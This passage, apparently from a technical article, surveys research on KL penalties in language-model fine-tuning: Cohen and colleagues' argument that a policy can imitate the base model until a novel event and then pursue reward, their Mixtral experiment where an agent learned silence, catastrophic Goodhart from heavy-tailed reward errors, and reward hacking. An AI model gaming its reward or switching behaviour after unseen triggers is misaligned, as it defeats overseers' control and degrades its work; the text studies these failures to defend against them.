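The proof takes any program in the predictor's mixture and adds an instruction to pursue reward once E has happened. The new program is at most Δ bits longer, so its prior weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's. Because E has never happened before, both programs have predicted the data so far equally well, and their relative weights haven't changed. (This is the D = 0 case in the earlier count of demonstrations, where no number of demonstrations separates two readings.) So at least a fraction 2^(−Δ) of the predictor's weight is already on programs that predict reward-seeking behavior after E, and a policy that behaves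 this way diverges from the predictor by at most Δ bits.

Δ doesn't depend on how long the agent acts, so a per-token limit can look stricter than it is. A limit of 0.01 nats per token allows 100 nats, or 144 bits, over 10,000 tokens. An agent can also imitate the base model until something new happens and save its allowed divergence for that moment.

More data from the trusted people helps very little. As the data grows, it comes to include the simplest events, so the complexity K(E) of the simplest event E that has not yet occurred rises. But Cohen and colleagues prove that it rises more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous data sets.

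The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but not that training would find it. For the policy to be dangerous, near-maximal reward must require harmful behavior, and the agent must be capable enough to work out how to get that reward. The total budget must also be at least Δ, which could be large for a realistic reward function. Cohen and colleagues don't conclude that KL is the wrong measure. They show that under a limit on total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability of any event), only reward-maximizing actions would gain probability, even if the base model were the trusted policy itself.

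### A test with a language model

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to write a teacher's lines in a conversation with a student. Mixtral-8x7B, which was only pretrained, wrote the student's lines and also served as the base model. A sentiment classifier scored the positivity of each student reply from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. The agent's total divergence from Mixtral over a 256-token conversation was capped at 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

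With a divergence budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, and the classifier scored its empty replies at a neutral 0.5. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, because after several silent turns Mixtral assigned a high probability to more silence. With 10 nats, the agent used almost its whole budget on the same strategy but couldn't fully carry it out.

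GPT-3.5-turbo compared the conversations and picked Mixtral's original teacher over the 20-nat agent 88.7% of the time and over the 10-nat agent 84.7% of the time. Doubling the conversation length without changing the total budget halved the divergence allowed per token, but empty lines stayed about as frequent with the 10-nat budget and became more frequent with the 20-nat budget.

An agent that stays within 10 nats of KL divergence from the base model can adopt a behavior completely only if the base model gives that behavior a probability of at least e^(−10), or about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence, so they infer that the agent's behavior was further from that of real people than from Mixtral's. But they didn't measure this, and Mixtral's training text may well include blank worksheets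 and broken transcripts. If so, Mixtral's prediction could be accurate, and the mistake would be treating that text as a record of trusted behavior.

The experiment supports the claim that an agent can redirect a predictor toward simple behavior with little divergence from the base model. It doesn't test whether reward-maximizing behavior is simple in general, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its reward.

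### "Don't do anything I mightn't do"

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the base model with a more pessimistic predictor from earlier work by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda. It assigns each action the lowest probability given by any plausible explanation of the trusted person's behavior, rather than averaging the explanations. Suppose two explanations remain plausible. One gives a 90% chance of accepting an invitation and a 10% chance of declining it, and the other gives 60% and 40%. The pessimistic predictor assigns 60% to accepting and 10% to declining. The remaining 30% is the probability that it asks a person for help.

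If the true explanation is among the plausible ones, the pessimistic predictor never gives an action a higher probability than the trusted person does. Any policy is then at least as far from the predictor as from the trusted person, so a limit on its distance from the predictor also holds for its distance from the person. The limit also rules out anything the trusted person would never do.

This protection is burdensome when demonstrations are few. Suppose the true explanation has a prior weight of one in a thousand and the developer wants to be 95% sure of never discarding it. She must then keep every explanation whose weight is above roughly one in 20,000. After five emails, many explanations would remain, and the system would often have to ask for help.

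The requests become rarer, because the sum over time of the cubed probability of asking is finite. But the sum would be finite even if the probability fell only slightly faster than one over the cube root of the number of actions, which would leave the probability near 1% after a million actions.

The method also needs a person available to answer, and it limits an agent that could outperform people by acting differently. Nobody yet has a practical way to compute it for a language model. Cohen and colleagues mention approximating it with several models, but are reluctant to endorse this where mistakes could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover every important possibility.

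### Errors in the reward

Even if the base model is perfectly trustworthy, the reward may be wrong. This matters more when a system infers the reward from a few demonstrations, because many reward functions fit five example emails equally well. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of a response and X is the error. The paper shows that the effect of a KL penalty depends on how often X is extreme. X is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t, and light-tailed otherwise.

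Their proof raises the probability of rewards above a high threshold t to about 1/t, which adds roughly 1 to the average reward. The table gives the divergence this requires for three distributions of the base model's rewards. In the power law, the probability of exceeding t is 1/t³, and the normal distribution has a standard deviation of 1.

| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding it | Power law (heavy) | Exponential (light) | Normal (light) |
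|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.37 nats | 0.67 nats | 5.0 nats |
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 nats | 0.94 nats | 50 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 nats | 1.0 nats | 5,000 nats |

With the power law, the divergence required falls toward zero as the threshold rises. A model can therefore achieve arbitrarily high average reward with almost no divergence by occasionally producing a response with an enormous score. If the enormous scores are errors, the true value of its responses hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Raising β doesn't help, because exp(r/β) has an infinite average for every β when the reward is heavy-tailed.

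With light tails, a small divergence from the base model can raise the average reward only by a limited amount. Suppose the true value V and the error X are independent and normal, with variances of 1 and 4 over the base model's responses. A divergence of one nat can then raise the average reward by at most 3.2, of which a fifth, or 0.63, is real improvement. If four times as many demonstrations cut the error's variance to 1, the real improvement at the same divergence would be 1.0. Errors of this kind make the real improvement much smaller, but they don't turn it into harm.

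The error must be independent of the true value, V, as another of Kwa and colleagues' examples shows. V has a standard normal distribution, and the error is zero except when V is between −1 and 1, where it has a mean of zero and a variance of 4. The reward is therefore correct on average at every level of quality, and its tails are light. Yet as we select for higher and higher rewards, the responses' average true value falls back to zero, the base model's own average, because the highest rewards come almost entirely from large positive errors on mediocre responses.

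Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in the two open reward models they tested. The scores that Starling 7B gave to 16,000 texts written by a chat model were roughly normal, although its scores for random tokens were harder to classify. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A model that produced the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would have diverged from the base model by 13.35 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. However, earlier work had found that too much optimization against a reward model lowers true quality. Kwa and colleagues attribute this decline to errors that aren't independent of quality.

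More recent attacks have found heavier tails. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model to find token sequences, including nonsense, that a Skywork reward model overrates. With a KL penalty, the rewards became heavy-tailed. As training continued, a second reward model's scores for the same outputs rose and then fell. The same rise and fall occurred in a separate experiment where the researchers made the training rewards heavy-tailed by raising them to a high power.

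The second model's scores leveled off instead of falling when Zhang and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with a Rényi divergence. Rényi divergences are a family of measures that runs from the KL divergence, at order 1, to the largest log-ratio, at infinite order. At order 2, the best policy multiplies a response's probability by a factor proportional to how far its reward exceeds a threshold, whereas under KL the factor grows exponentially with the reward.

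Part of the benefit may come simply from a stronger penalty. Zhang and colleagues used β = 1 throughout, and Rényi divergence of order above 1 is always at least as large as KL divergence for the same pair of models. They also used reward models instead of people to judge quality.

A simpler defense is a reward with an upper limit. The reward that PARED infers from demonstrations, for example, is the log of a probability, so it can't exceed zero. This rules out catastrophic Goodhart, though the reward can still be wrong. Limiting the reward can also introduce errors. Kwa and colleagues describe a stock-trading agent that would ignore very large gains and losses if its developer clipped its rewards.

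### How far the arguments apply to present systems

No existing language model performs Solomonoff induction, and Cohen and colleagues say that today's systems are too weak to show the exact failure they describe. They also assume that all leading models are trained with a KL penalty, but some recent recipes omit it. Lambert reports that in one such recipe, for agents that work in a computer terminal, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final version has none.

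Lambert adds that rewards a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests, are much less prone to over-optimization than learned reward models. No program can check whether an email sounds like a particular user. A system that learns her style by reinforcement therefore has to rely on an inferred reward, and these arguments still apply to it.

Some recent work focuses on the reward instead. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the KL penalty a "last-resort hedge", because it limits how far a model can follow a bad reward but doesn't improve the reward itself. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a reward model to avoid overrating unfamiliar responses. Removing the KL penalty with an ordinary reward model led to reward hacking, in which a model exploits mistakes in its reward,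 but removing it with the pessimistic one improved the model's performance. This approach applies to the reward the same caution that Cohen and colleagues apply to the base model.

Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations avoids much of the problem because it has no reward for the model to exploit. If the developer could set each probability directly, with five demonstrations and a forward penalty of λ = 5, the probability of a harmful response would fall from one in a million under the base model to one in two million.

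Staying close to the base model keeps behavior safe only on the demonstrated prompts. Models trained on insecure code became broadly misaligned even though they learned from demonstrations without any reward. Methods such as DITTO also reintroduce an inferred reward by turning demonstrations into preferences.

For a firmer guarantee, a developer can optimize by generating several responses and keeping the best. If she generates 16, a harmful response can be chosen only if it is among them, so its probability is at most 16 times its original probability, however wrong the reward is. For a one-in-a-million response, that is 0.0016%. The largest possible log-ratio between the new and original probabilities is ln 16, or about 2.8 nats. A KL limit of 2.8 nats would allow the same response to reach a probability of about 24%.
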